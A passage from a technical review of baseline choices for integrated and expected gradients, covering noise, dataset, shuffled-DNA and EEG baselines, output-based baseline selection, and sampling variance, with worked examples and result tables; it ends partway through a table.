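The test shows that a single noise image is too noisy a reference, but it doesn't show that paths are unimportant once the baseline noise is gone. All 16 paths start from the same noise image, so they share its speckles. In a linear model, every path from one baseline gives the same attributions, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, with the same random error from $x'_i$. Averaging over paths therefore can't reduce that error, while averaging over 16 baselines cuts it to a quarter. A fairer test would give each of the 16 random paths its own baseline.

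The study's own results also suggest that paths can matter. A reduced version with nine random paths of 11 steps each takes about as much computation as one straight line of 100 steps. From a single noise baseline, the nine paths scored 0.114 on deletion and 0.398 on insertion, better than the straight line's 0.127 and 0.347, but they did worse on faithfulness correlation and class similarity. The study has no matching run with nine baselines and 11 steps each, which someone with limited compute would want to see.

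### Is noise better than real images?

In the table, noise baselines have a better deletion score than real images (0.090 against 0.174), but the difference may not come from the baselines alone, because the two methods computed gradients differently. Each line from a noise baseline took 101 gradient calls, so 16 lines took 1,616. For EG with dataset images, Kavak and Wachinger used a routine from Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, which follows the usual sampling method of one gradient call per sample.

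Kavak and Wachinger don't give the number of samples in their description of this method's settings. If they kept Captum's default of 5, the 16 noise baselines used more than 300 times as many gradient calls as this method. If they used 100 samples, to match the 100 steps of most other methods, the noise baselines still used 16 times as many. With so few samples, much of the gap could be sampling error, so the comparison can't show which distribution is better.

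The comparison with a single noise baseline, which used 101 gradient calls, has no clear winner. Noise had the better deletion score in five of the six settings, and dataset images had the better insertion score in five. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, dataset images scored slightly better on both, and their class similarity of 0.308 nearly matched the 0.305 of the 16 noise baselines. No experiment used 16 training images with 100 steps each, though one would be easy to run.

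The colour that replaces removed pixels also matters, because it acts as a perturbation metric's own baseline. Kavak and Wachinger used the mean colour of the training data so that the replacement would not match IG's black baseline. On their scale from −1 to 1, the ImageNet mean is about −0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue, which is close to 0, the centre of the noise.

In a linear model, replacing a pixel value $x_i$ with the filler $m$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - m)$. The average attribution from noise centred on 0 is $w_i x_i$, which is almost the same when $m$ is close to 0. The attribution from a black baseline is $w_i(x_i + 1)$, which ranks pixels differently. The filler therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of noise over black. It doesn't obviously favour noise over dataset images, however, because those also average to roughly the mean colour.

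The most important missing control is a plain grey image, which has the same centre as the noise but no speckles and would be easy to add. In the test by Kim and colleagues, IG did much better with a mean-colour baseline than with zeros. A grey baseline might therefore achieve part of what the 16 noise images do, with a sixteenth of the computation. The study also did not test uniform noise, so it does not show whether the Gaussian shape matters.

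The experiments do establish that a black baseline is a bad default for photographs, that an image generator adds little beyond its noise, and that one random baseline is not enough. For someone without access to training images, averaging over noise is an easy and reasonable choice. For someone with access, it also matters what the network outputs for noise, because the attributions explain the difference from that output. The network was probably never trained on noise, so its average output for noise may be hard to interpret.

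### Do real images give the background too much credit?

In 2023 Yang, Akhtar and colleagues argued in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that EG with dataset images often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. Their evidence is a set of example maps in which EG highlights areas around the object, while their own method, which chooses baselines based on the model's output, highlights mostly the object.

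A plausible mechanism is that a black baseline gives dark backgrounds almost no credit, while a random photograph differs from the input nearly everywhere. Every small or noisy gradient in the background is then multiplied by a sizeable difference. The random part of these products averages out with enough samples, but Yang and colleagues used only 20 baselines with one random position each. They report that EG improved with more gradient calls. They say this is because a larger sample is more likely to include images similar to the input, but less sampling error would have the same effect.

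In their own measurements on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, EG ranked pixels better than IG even with 20 samples, although its maps looked worse in the background. With ResNet-34, EG's insertion score was 0.526 against 0.489 for IG, and its deletion score was 0.259 against 0.425.

Two of Kavak and Wachinger's datasets mark where the object is, which allows a more direct check. The pixel with the highest attribution fell on the object in 77 per cent of cases for EG with dataset images and 71 per cent for IG with a black baseline. The shares of the top 1,000 pixels that fell on the object were 72 and 68 per cent. When the number of top pixels was set to the number in the object, both methods scored 61 per cent. By these measures, EG doesn't favour the background more than IG with a black baseline does, but it does favour it more than the 16 noise baselines, which scored 85,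 80 and 65 per cent. The unknown number of samples affects this comparison too.

It is also possible that the network uses the background. Sturmfels and colleagues made a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner indicates the correct answer. A network trained on these images relied heavily on the corner, and EG correctly highlighted it. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, drew a neat outline of the digit that most people would find more convincing. Attributions on the background are an error only if the network does not use it, and neither an example map nor a measure based on object outlines can show whether it does. In Kavak and Wachinger's tests, guided backpropagation, an older method, put its top pixel on the object 84 per cent of the time, yet it produced almost the same map whichever class they chose to explain.

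### Shuffled DNA

Noise and blur make little sense for text-like data such as DNA. Networks that read DNA usually encode each letter (A, C, G or T) as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the others 0. A baseline of all zeros represents no letter at all, which never occurs in training. Random letters are valid input, but they don't have the statistics of real DNA. In human DNA, for example, the pair CG is much rarer than the frequencies of C and G would suggest. With random baselines, part of the output difference may arise only because the input looks more like human DNA than the baselines do.

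A common solution is to shuffle the input sequence while preserving its dinucleotide counts, meaning how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs. Mixing up the letters at random does not preserve these counts. One method that does is to treat the sequence as a walk between four points labelled A, C, G and T, where each pair of adjacent letters in the sequence is an arrow from the first letter to the second. Any other walk that starts at the same letter and uses every arrow exactly once gives a sequence with the same letter and pair counts.

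The sequence ACGATCA, for example, has the arrows AC, CG, GA, AT, TC and CA. Starting again from A but following the arrow to T first, one can continue to C, G, A, C and A, which gives ATCGACA. Every pair still occurs exactly once, but the longer patterns have changed, and ACG and GAT, for instance, no longer appear. Researchers are usually looking for these longer patterns, because many proteins that switch genes on and off recognise short DNA motifs of around six to twelve letters.

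With such a shuffle, "absent" means that a position holds a letter from a sequence with the same composition but without the original motifs. If the input has a G at some position and the shuffle has an A, the number for G changes from 0 to 1 along the line and the number for A changes from 1 to 0. The position's attribution is the sum of the attributions to its four numbers. If the shuffle also has a G there, the position gets zero, so one shuffle is not enough. Averaging over many shuffles makes this a case of expected gradients, with a different baseline distribution for every input.

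Using shuffled sequences as baselines removes from the explanation any property that shuffling preserves. Suppose a model's output is the share of letters that are C or G. Every shuffle has the same share as the input, so the attributions sum to zero. Individual letters still get nonzero attributions, positive for most Cs and Gs and negative for most As and Ts, and a reader could mistake a cluster of Cs and Gs for a motif. It therefore helps to check the sum of the attributions as well as the map. If the output for the shuffles is nearly as high as for the input, the model is responding mainly to composition.

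Repetitive sequences cause a different problem. The only way to shuffle ACACAC while keeping its first letter and its counts of adjacent pairs is to leave it unchanged, so the baseline equals the input and every attribution is zero. In general, the points on the line between a baseline and the input are also unrealistic, because halfway between an A and a G the network receives half of each, which no real sequence contains.

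### Zero or noise for brain signals

For recorded signals, zero seems like a natural baseline because it means silence. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) examined whether a noise baseline gives different attributions. The study trained a network on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity on the scalp, from 70 people with depression and 70 without. The network classified two-second segments from 19 electrodes. The study applied IG with 100 steps to 4,000 correctly classified segments.

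In their methods section, Šarčević and Frid describe a zero baseline and a baseline of Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The noise is meant to keep the general statistics of the recordings while destroying their patterns over time. In the results section, however, they compare the zero baseline with "subject-specific local baselines", so it isn't clear that the reported comparison is between zero and noise. They find consistently high agreement between the electrode rankings and conclude that the main patterns are reasonably stable.

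This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Before ranking the 19 electrodes, the researchers averaged the absolute attributions over all 400 time points of a segment, and then over segments, people and training runs. Such averages can agree even if the explanations of single segments differ a lot. The researchers also rescaled each electrode's signal to a mean of zero, so the zero baseline and the noise have the same mean, and a nearly linear network would give the same result for both, apart from random variation.

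The study found a larger disagreement between DeepSHAP, which used 40 real training segments as baselines, and the other methods, with rank correlations of only 0.36 to 0.44 between their electrode rankings. IG agreed much better with two methods that use no baseline of this kind, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.89. DeepSHAP and IG differed in both method and baselines, so either could explain the disagreement. But in the climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues, IG and DeepSHAP gave almost the same maps when they used the same baseline, which gives some reason to suspect the real baselines here.

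Independent noise also differs from the recordings used to train this network. Šarčević and Frid filtered the recordings to keep frequencies between 0.1 and 40 Hz. At their sampling rate of 200 Hz, independent noise spreads its power evenly up to 100 Hz, so about 60 per cent of it lies at frequencies that were almost absent from the training data. Filtering the noise in the same way would fix this. A baseline could also keep the strength of every frequency in the input while randomising the timing of the waves, much as a dinucleotide shuffle keeps the pairs. But several studies have linked depression to changes in the strength of alpha waves, at around 8 to 12 Hz. A baseline with the same alpha strength as the input would leave that difference out of the total to be explained, even if it is what the network detects.

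## Selecting or weighting baselines by the model's own output

Noise, blur and shuffled sequences look uninformative to a person, but a network can still make a confident prediction for them. Some researchers therefore think a good baseline is an input with a neutral output, whatever it looks like, because they consider a feature absent when the model has no evidence to go on. Sundararajan and colleagues had already recommended a baseline with a near-zero score. Newer methods use the model's output to choose, weight or build the baselines, so the baseline distribution $D$ depends on the model being explained.

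### Observations with a neutral prediction

Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the attribution question should determine the choice of background dataset, rather than representativeness or convenience. For the common question of why a model gave this output rather than its average prediction, Hentschel proposes using the observed data but favouring observations whose predictions are close to that average. The proposal concerns Shapley values, but the same distribution can serve as $D$ in expected gradients.

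Suppose a model calculates a worker's dose of a chemical as concentration times hours of exposure, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The data contain four workers, with values $(0,0)$, $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(2,2)$.

1. Compute the model's output for every observation. The doses are 0, 2, 2 and 4.
2. Average them. The neutral output is 2.
3. Weight each observation by how close its output is to 2. The strictest version keeps only the two workers with a dose of exactly 2, while a softer one could use a bell curve centred on 2.
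4. Compute integrated gradients from each observation and take the weighted average.

For a fifth worker with the values $(3,1)$ and a dose of 3, the strict version compares with the alternatives as follows:

| Baselines | Average output | Attribution of concentration | Attribution of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four workers | 2 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| The two neutral workers | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| The mean input, $(1.25, 1.25)$ | 1.56 | 1.97 | −0.53 |

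The mean input isn't a neutral baseline here, because a nonlinear model's output at the mean input generally differs from its mean output. In these data, high concentrations tend to go with long hours, so the average dose is higher than the average concentration times the average hours. Attributions that use the mean worker as the baseline therefore explain a difference of 1.44, although the difference from the average prediction is 1.

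The first two rows divide the same total differently. Of all four workers, one has a dose 3 below the fifth worker's and another has a dose 1 above it, so the average mixes positive and negative differences. Each neutral worker's dose is exactly 1 below the fifth worker's, so with neutral observations every comparison covers the same gap, though a single feature's contributions can still cancel.

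### Many different inputs are neutral

Many baselines can give the same neutral output, because the output is a single number and a baseline has one number for each feature. Suppose the lender's model is again $f = 0.5 \times \text{income} - \text{debt}$, and the lender approves any score of 0 or more. The applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 scores −1. Someone with an income of 2 and a debt of 1 is at the cut-off, and so is someone with an income of 8 and a debt of 4. With the first person as the baseline, the applicant's income gets +1 and debt gets −2. With the second, income gets −2 and debt gets +1.

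Both explanations correctly account for the shortfall of 1, but they differ on whether income helped. Hentschel's use of observed data matters here because the mix depends on how often each kind of borderline applicant occurs. A method that searches for any neutral input needs another way to choose between the explanations.

A neutral output also doesn't guarantee that evidence is absent. With $f = x_1 - x_2$, the input $(5,5)$ has an output of 0 because two strong pieces of evidence cancel. If this input is the baseline, any feature that equals 5 in the explained input gets zero attribution, so baseline blindness can return even when the baseline's output is exactly neutral. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* connects the choice of baseline with absence in the sense of a feature missing from the input, which a neutral prediction doesn't ensure.

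### Weighting baselines by how well they work

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, weight baselines by the quality of the resulting attributions, which they estimate separately for each photograph:

1. Compute integrated gradients from every baseline and rank the pixels.
2. For each ranking, find how many of the top pixels one must replace with a neutral value to halve the score of the explained class. Call this number $d$.
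3. Give each baseline a weight proportional to $1/d$, scaled so that the weights sum to 1.
4. Take the weighted average of the attributions.

If three baselines need 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 pixels, their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Tran and colleagues borrow the halfway mark from toxicology, where the LD50 is the dose that kills half of the test animals. A binary search finds $d$ without trying every number of pixels. (The printed pseudocode has the two directions of the search swapped, so the definition is the safer guide.)

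They tested the method on correctly classified images from ImageNet and COCO with seven networks. Each image had six baselines: black, white, its own median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two images of uniform noise. EG gave all six equal weight. Besides deletion, they measured overlap, which is how much the top pixels lie within the object's outline. They also combined the weights with SmoothGrad's noisy copies and with IDGI, which reweights each step along the path by how much the output changes there.

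| Attribution from each baseline | Deletion, equal weights | Deletion, fitted weights | Overlap, equal weights | Overlap, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.407 | 0.455 |
| With SmoothGrad noise | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| IDGI | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.612 | 0.620 |

Lower deletion and higher overlap are better, so the fitted weights gave the best result in every comparison. With ordinary integrated gradients, the deletion score improved by between 19 per cent (the transformer ViT-B/16) and 36 per cent (ResNet101). Using fitted weights took 3.45 seconds per image, compared with 0.60 for EG.

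The deletion result is partly circular, because the weights are larger for baselines that do well in a deletion test on the same image. Overlap is a more independent check, and it improved on all seven networks. However, it also penalises attributions to background that the network uses. With IDGI, the gains shrink to about 5 per cent on deletion and 1 per cent on overlap. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from suppressing noise that a better treatment of the path would also remove.

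The comparison also favors weighting because its six baselines include solid black and solid white images, which are often poor choices. Dropping every baseline with less than a quarter of the average weight left the scores almost unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find the bad baselines in a mixed set, but not that weighting would help with a well-chosen set of real images.

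Tan's *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) raises a more general doubt about tests that replace pixels. One well-known test replaces each pixel with its opposite value and another uses a random value, but nothing guarantees that either value is neutral for the model. Tan defines "no information" as a maximum-entropy prediction, in which every class has the same probability.

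### A reference in the space of predictions

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, adopt Tan's notion but don't choose a baseline image in advance. They choose the neutral prediction and then change the photograph until the network's output approaches it:

1. Record the network's probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The target is 1/1,000 for each.
2. Plot a route from the first set of probabilities to the second, with a series of intermediate predictions as waypoints.
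3. Change the pixels in small steps so that the prediction follows the waypoints. Two penalties favour changes and images that are smooth, without speckles.
4. Add up the gradients of the explained class's score along this sequence of images, each multiplied by the change in the pixels. The last image serves as the baseline.

The route in step 2 uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1, so their square roots form a point on a sphere of radius 1. The waypoints lie on the shortest arc between the original prediction $p$ and the neutral one $q$:

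$$s(\beta) = \frac{\sin((1-\beta)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\beta\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q}, \qquad \cos\theta = \sum_c \sqrt{p_c q_c}$$

Here $\beta$ runs from 0 to 1, and squaring the entries of $s(\beta)$ gives the waypoint's probabilities. If two classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their probabilities at the halfway waypoint are 0.72 and 0.28. On this scale, a change from 0.01 to 0.02 is larger than one from 0.50 to 0.51, which makes sense because the first change doubles the probability.

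Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods, including EG, on 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks. EG used eight baselines with 16 steps each. FRInGe beat EG on insertion and deletion for every network. On five networks, it also scored best of all eleven methods on a version of insertion that takes attribution magnitudes into account. This metric penalises mismatches, such as when pixels with 30 per cent of the total attribution restore 80 per cent of the network's confidence.

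The results for ResNet-50 include SmoothGrad and BlurIG, which follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one:

| Method | Magnitude-aware insertion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.516 | 0.481 | 0.226 |
| EG | 0.507 | 0.482 | 0.205 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.582 | 0.144 |
| BlurIG | 0.619 | 0.621 | 0.128 |
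| FRInGe without smoothness penalties | 0.477 | 0.403 | 0.261 |
| FRInGe | 0.648 | 0.581 | 0.161 |

BlurIG had the best insertion and deletion scores on all six networks, perhaps because these tests also replace pixels with blurred ones. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe on some of the test photographs, which may make its results look slightly better.

The results without smoothness penalties cast more doubt on the idea of a neutral reference. That version of FRInGe aims at the same neutral prediction, but it did worse than EG on insertion and deletion for every network. Another version kept the penalty on rough images but dropped the one on rough changes. It still beat EG on insertion for all six networks, even though its prediction barely moved towards neutrality on the one photograph for which the paper shows its path, where normalised entropy rose by only about 0.01. The smoothing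 therefore seems to account for much of FRInGe's success, and the experiments don't isolate what the neutral target adds.

FRInGe also often misses its target of a uniform prediction. Without a limit on the size of each pixel change, the final predictions for ResNet-50 were on average 2.4 away from uniform in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In natural-log units, that is about as far as an even split among 88 classes is from an even split among 1,000. The benchmark used a limit, which tends to leave predictions further from uniform. Completeness applies to the image the procedure actually reaches, but with the limit on, the ResNet-50 attributions still missed the correct sum by 42 per cent on average. FRInGe took between 4.7 and 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps. For ResNet-152, this meant more than five minutes per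 photograph on an H100 graphics processor.

When Martino and Tschiatschek removed both the smoothness penalties and the geometric correction to the steps, the prediction for their example photograph changed substantially, but the picture still looked much like the original. So an image can produce a nearly neutral prediction and still plainly show the object.

### Generating a baseline from another class

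The target prediction need not be neutral. Martino and Tschiatschek mention that it could favour a chosen alternative class, an idea that Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, had already pursued by other means. They wanted to explain why a network chose one class and not a particular other one, for example why it read a digit as a 0 and not as a 6. The ideal baseline for that is a 6 that resembles the given 0 as closely as possible. For an input $x$ and an alternative class $t$, they look for the image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

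$$\|x - \tilde{x}\| - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_t(\tilde{x})$$

The first term keeps the baseline close to the input. $R$ is the probability that the image is realistic, and $S_t$ is the probability that the classifier being explained gives to class $t$. They trained an image generator to produce such baselines instead of solving this problem for every input. A second network learned to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the classifier, with its weights fixed, was used to check whether each image belonged to the right class. For the 0, the generator kept the C-shaped part of the digit, erased the top right and closed the lower loop.

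A numerical test used images with an object pasted onto a scene and treated every combination of object and scene as a class. If two classes share either the object or the scene, the attributions should fall on the part that differs. The score is the average absolute attribution in the shared area divided by the average in the differing area, so lower is better. EG drew its baselines only from the alternative class.

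| What differs between the classes | IG, zero baseline | IG, nearest training image | EG, alternative class | IG, GANMEX baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.711 | 0.850 | 0.610 | 0.459 |
| Scene | 2.440 | 1.254 | 1.074 | 1.027 |

The generated baselines did best, but when the scene differed, their lead over EG was small and the shared object still got slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene. (The printed overall score for the nearest training image, 0.852, is probably a misprint for about 1.05.)

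Shih and colleagues also replaced the weights of a digit classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time. The maps from GANMEX baselines broke down, as they should, while the maps from EG still roughly showed the digit. However, the generated baselines changed along with the classifier, which could also have changed the maps. They report that success depends on the number of classes, the number of images per class, the image size and the difficulty of the task. GANMEX might still be useful for studying misclassifications when there are a few well-separated classes and plenty of data. For most other users, EG with real images from the alternative class is much simpler and came fairly close in performance.

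### Linearity can fail

With a fixed $D$, the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. This can fail if the weights depend on the model's output. Suppose the baselines are $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the input is $(1,1)$ and the neutral output is 0. To favour baselines with outputs near 0, suppose also that each baseline's weight is proportional to $1/(1 + 2|f(x')|)$, a rule invented for this example.

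For $f = x_2$, the baseline outputs are 0 and 1, so the unscaled weights are 1 and 1/3, which become 3/4 and 1/4 when scaled to sum to 1. Feature 2 gets an attribution of 1 from the first baseline and 0 from the second, so its weighted average is 0.75. Doubling the model to $2x_2$ should double this to 1.5. But the baseline outputs are now 0 and 2, the weights become 5/6 and 1/6, and feature 2 gets $5/6 \times 2 \approx 1.67$.

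The attributions pass a completeness check. The weighted average output of the baselines is $1/6 \times 2 = 0.33$, and the attributions correctly sum to $2 - 0.33$.

Dividing the outputs by their spread over the baselines would make the weights independent of scale. The weights that Tran and colleagues use already have this property, because halving a doubled score takes the same number of pixels. Sums of models are harder to fix. Take $f = x_2$ and $g = x_1 x_2$ with the same baselines and the invented weights:

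| Model | Weights of the two baselines | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 3/4, 1/4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| $g$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| *Sum of the two rows above* | | *0.75* | *1* |
| $f + g$ | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.625 | 1.125 |

Here even the total is the same, 1.75, and only the split differs. Rescaling can't correct this, because $g$ has the same output for both baselines, while the outputs of $f$ and $f + g$ differ between them.

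The failure of linearity matters when a model is the average of several networks, or when a bank adds up expected losses from several sources and wants to explain each part. It can be avoided by computing the weights once, from the combined output, and using them for every part. With the weights fixed at 3/4 and 1/4, the attributions for $g$ are 0.625 and 0.375, and the parts' attributions again add up to those of the combined output. The failure matters little to someone who explains a single network's output and never combines attributions.

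### Comparing attributions between inputs

If the weights also depend on the input, attributions for different inputs explain different gaps between the model's output and the baseline average, as they do when each input is compared only with similar cases. If two photographs both score 0.9 but their baselines average 0.1 and 0.4, the gaps are 0.8 and 0.5, so an attribution of 0.2 is a quarter of the first gap and two fifths of the second. Weighted Integrated Gradients, FRInGe and GANMEX have this problem. Hentschel's distribution avoids it when built around the average prediction, because it then changes with the model but not with the input.

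The main reply is that comparing against a fixed population can explain a difference the user isn't interested in. For example, a hospital might admit patients whose predicted risk is above 10 per cent, when the average is 2 per cent. For a patient at 11 per cent, a comparison with all patients explains a gap of 9 percentage points, mostly through the features that distinguish sick people from healthy ones. The doctor may only want to know why this patient's risk was above the threshold. Patients with predictions near 10 per cent are better baselines for that, even though the hospital has to run the model to find them.

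In this case the hospital can select its borderline patients once and use them as baselines for everyone, which keeps the attributions comparable. Baselines chosen separately for each input make more sense when the question changes, as when Shih and colleagues ask about a different alternative class each time.

### When is there a neutral output?

The output that baselines should have is clearest when there is a decision threshold, because the output at which the decision changes is known and has a practical meaning. Without a threshold, even a two-class model has several possible neutral outputs. If a disease affects one patient in a hundred, someone who knows nothing about a patient should estimate the risk at 1 per cent. An output of 50 per cent means that the two outcomes are equally likely, but for a rare disease it takes a lot of evidence to reach that estimate.

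With many classes, whether a uniform prediction is neutral depends on how the developers defined the classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include roughly 120 breeds of dog. A uniform prediction gives a beagle and a goldfinch the same probability, 0.1 per cent, but it favours dogs over goldfinches because the dog breeds have a combined probability of about 12 per cent.

The same problem arises in FRInGe-B, a version of Martino and Tschiatschek's method that needs less computation because it combines all classes except the explained one into a single group. They keep the reference probability of the explained class at 1/1,000, while a uniform prediction over the two groups would put it at 1/2. These two references are 6.9 apart on the log-odds scale. The first is neutral if the alternatives are counted as 1,000 classes and the second if they are counted as two groups, and the network doesn't determine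 which count to use.

In regression, there is no predicted value, such as a particular temperature or house price, that means "no evidence". Using the average prediction, as Hentschel does, is a sensible convention, but the median or last year's value may suit a particular question better. There can also be very little data near the average, as when nearly all patients have a predicted risk close to 0 or 1. The few patients with predictions near the average are then probably unusual, and concentrating the baseline distribution on them makes everyone's attributions depend on those few. Widening the range of acceptable predictions brings in more typical patients, but once the range covers every prediction, the method is ordinary EG over the whole population again.

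## How many samples: variance and how to spend the gradient budget

Once we have chosen $D$, the expected gradient of each feature is fixed, but in practice we can only estimate it. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how we divide the gradient calls between baselines and positions on the line from each baseline to the input. With 100 calls, we could use 100 baselines with one position each, 10 baselines with 10 positions each, or one random baseline with 100 positions. All three estimates are right on average, but in the example below their typical errors differ by a factor of almost eight.

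### Noise from baselines and noise from positions

Consider a single draw. Pick a baseline $x'$ from $D$ and a position $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute

$$Z = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a fixed baseline $x'$, averaging $Z$ over all positions gives $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$. Averaging that over all baselines gives $\mathrm{EG}_i(x)$, so a single draw of $Z$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{EG}_i(x)$.

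To see how far off it can be, group the possible draws by baseline. The law of total variance says that the variance of $Z$ is the variance of the group averages plus the average variance inside the groups:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{x'}\big(\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big)}_{V_b} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{Var}_\alpha(Z \mid x')\big]}_{V_w}$$

The between-baseline variance $V_b$ measures how much exact integrated gradients differ from one baseline to another, so it is zero if $D$ contains only one baseline. The within-path variance $V_w$ measures how much the gradient term varies along a line, and it is zero for a linear model.

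For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ again, with the input $(1,1)$ and the equally likely baselines $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the exact attribution of $x_1$ is 3/4. From $(0,0)$, $Z$ equals $\alpha$, which has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. From $(0,1)$, $Z$ is 1 at every position. The two integrated gradients, 1/2 and 1, each lie 1/4 from their mean, so $V_b = 1/16$. The within-path variance is the average of 1/12 and 0, so $V_w = 1/24$. One draw has a variance of $V_b + V_w = 5/48$ and a standard deviation of 0.32, which is large for an attribution of 0.75.

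### One position per baseline

Now draw $m$ baselines and $T$ random positions on each line. Averaging over $T$ positions divides the within-path variance by $T$ but leaves the difference between baselines untouched, so each line's average has a variance of $V_b + V_w/T$. Averaging over $m$ independent lines divides this by $m$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i\big) = \frac{V_b}{m} + \frac{V_w}{mT}$$

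The estimate takes $mT$ gradient calls. If that number is fixed, the term with $V_w$ is the same however the calls are split between $m$ and $T$, while the term with $V_b$ shrinks as $m$ grows. Under independent random sampling, the best choice is therefore $T = 1$, which means drawing a new baseline for every call.

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error. In the example, 100 baselines with one position each give a standard error of 0.032. Ten baselines with ten positions each give 0.082, no better than 16 baselines with one position each, which take only 16 gradient calls. One random baseline with 100 positions gives 0.25. Using unlimited positions on each of the ten lines would only lower 0.082 to 0.079, because nearly all of that error comes from having ten baselines.

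With one position per baseline, $n$ calls give a variance of $(V_b + V_w)/n$. In the example, reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes $(5/48)/0.01^2$, or about 1,042 calls. The standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many calls.

One position per baseline works well partly because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is exact everywhere on a straight line. *Causal Integrated Gradients* describes a variant of EG that bends the path to follow cause and effect among the features. The variant has to estimate the path's direction from the difference between neighbouring positions, which is less accurate when there are few positions. It therefore gains more from extra positions on each path than from extra baselines. In a synthetic test with equal budgets, using several baselines did worse than using a single baseline with more positions.

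### Steep paths need more samples

Within-path variance can be much larger than in the example. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots a classifier's output along the line from a baseline to a photograph. The output rises near the baseline and then flattens, so the large gradients are concentrated at small $\alpha$.

Suppose a model with one feature has an output that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the first tenth of the line from the baseline to the input, then stays at 1. A random position on the line has a one in ten chance of landing on the slope, where $Z$ is 10. Everywhere else $Z$ is 0. The mean is 1, which is the correct attribution, but the variance is 9. One hundred gradient calls therefore give a standard error of 0.3, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 90,000 calls.

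*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence of how much this depends on the baseline. It used EG to explain language models that answer multiple-choice questions. The explained output is the probability the model leaves undecided between one answer and its alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 1. One test on four synthetic questions used a single baseline per question, so all of the sampling noise came from the positions. The attributions typically missed the correct sum by 0.014 when the baseline was a similar prompt with one test result removed, and by 0.64 when it was a prompt with every number in the token representations set to zero.

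A small trial run with 50 baselines and two independent positions on each line can show how many calls a model needs. Half the average squared difference between the two results on a line estimates $V_w$, and the covariance of the two results across baselines estimates $V_b$. The number of calls needed is the sum of these two estimates divided by the square of the tolerable error. One trial covers all features, but those with noisy attributions need more calls.

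If only the total variance is needed, the sample variance of ordinary one-position draws estimates $V_b + V_w$ directly. Merrick and Taly show that their confidence interval for averages over reference cases still holds when each case has its own independent random draw. For EG, the interval given by the mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ products, therefore accounts for both kinds of noise. Making this interval ten times narrower takes about 100 times as many draws.

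A trial run can miss rare, steep stretches. If the output rises only within a stretch covering 1 per cent of the line, 37 per cent of trials with 100 random positions will miss that stretch and give a variance estimate of zero.

### When several positions per line still pay

Sampling several positions per baseline makes sense when there are few baselines. If a hospital has only 20 suitable comparison patients, 1,000 gradient calls allow about 50 positions on the line from each patient to the input. Sampling several positions also makes sense when there is a single known baseline, such as an earlier forecast.

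Inspecting individual comparisons requires separate integrated gradients for each baseline, which can take many gradient evaluations. For one synthetic question, Achara and colleagues computed them from 128 reference prompts and checked that each set of attributions had the right sum. They used 512 positions along the path for 123 of the prompts and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations for one explanation.

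The positions along each line can also be evenly spaced instead of random. If $T$ evenly spaced positions make the error along each line negligible, the remaining variance is $V_b/m$. Using the same $mT$ calls on separate baselines gives $(V_b + V_w)/(mT)$, so full lines have lower variance only if $V_w$ is more than $T - 1$ times $V_b$. Kavak and Wachinger used 16 noise baselines with 101 calls each, so their design has lower variance than 1,616 random draws only if the within-path variance is over 100 times the between-baseline variance. That is possible if the path is very steep and the baselines all give similar attributions. In the product example, $V_w$ is smaller than $V_b$.

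### Spreading the draws more evenly

Random draws leave gaps and clusters, and avoiding them takes no extra gradient calls. Stratified sampling spreads the positions by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal intervals, called strata, drawing one position from each, and pairing the positions with baselines at random. Going through the background dataset in random order, without repeating an item until every item has been used, can spread the baselines.

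The table compares several ways to spend 100 calls on the attribution of $x_1$ in the example:

| Baselines | Positions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random draws | Random | 0.032 |
| 100 random draws | One from each of 100 strata | 0.029 |
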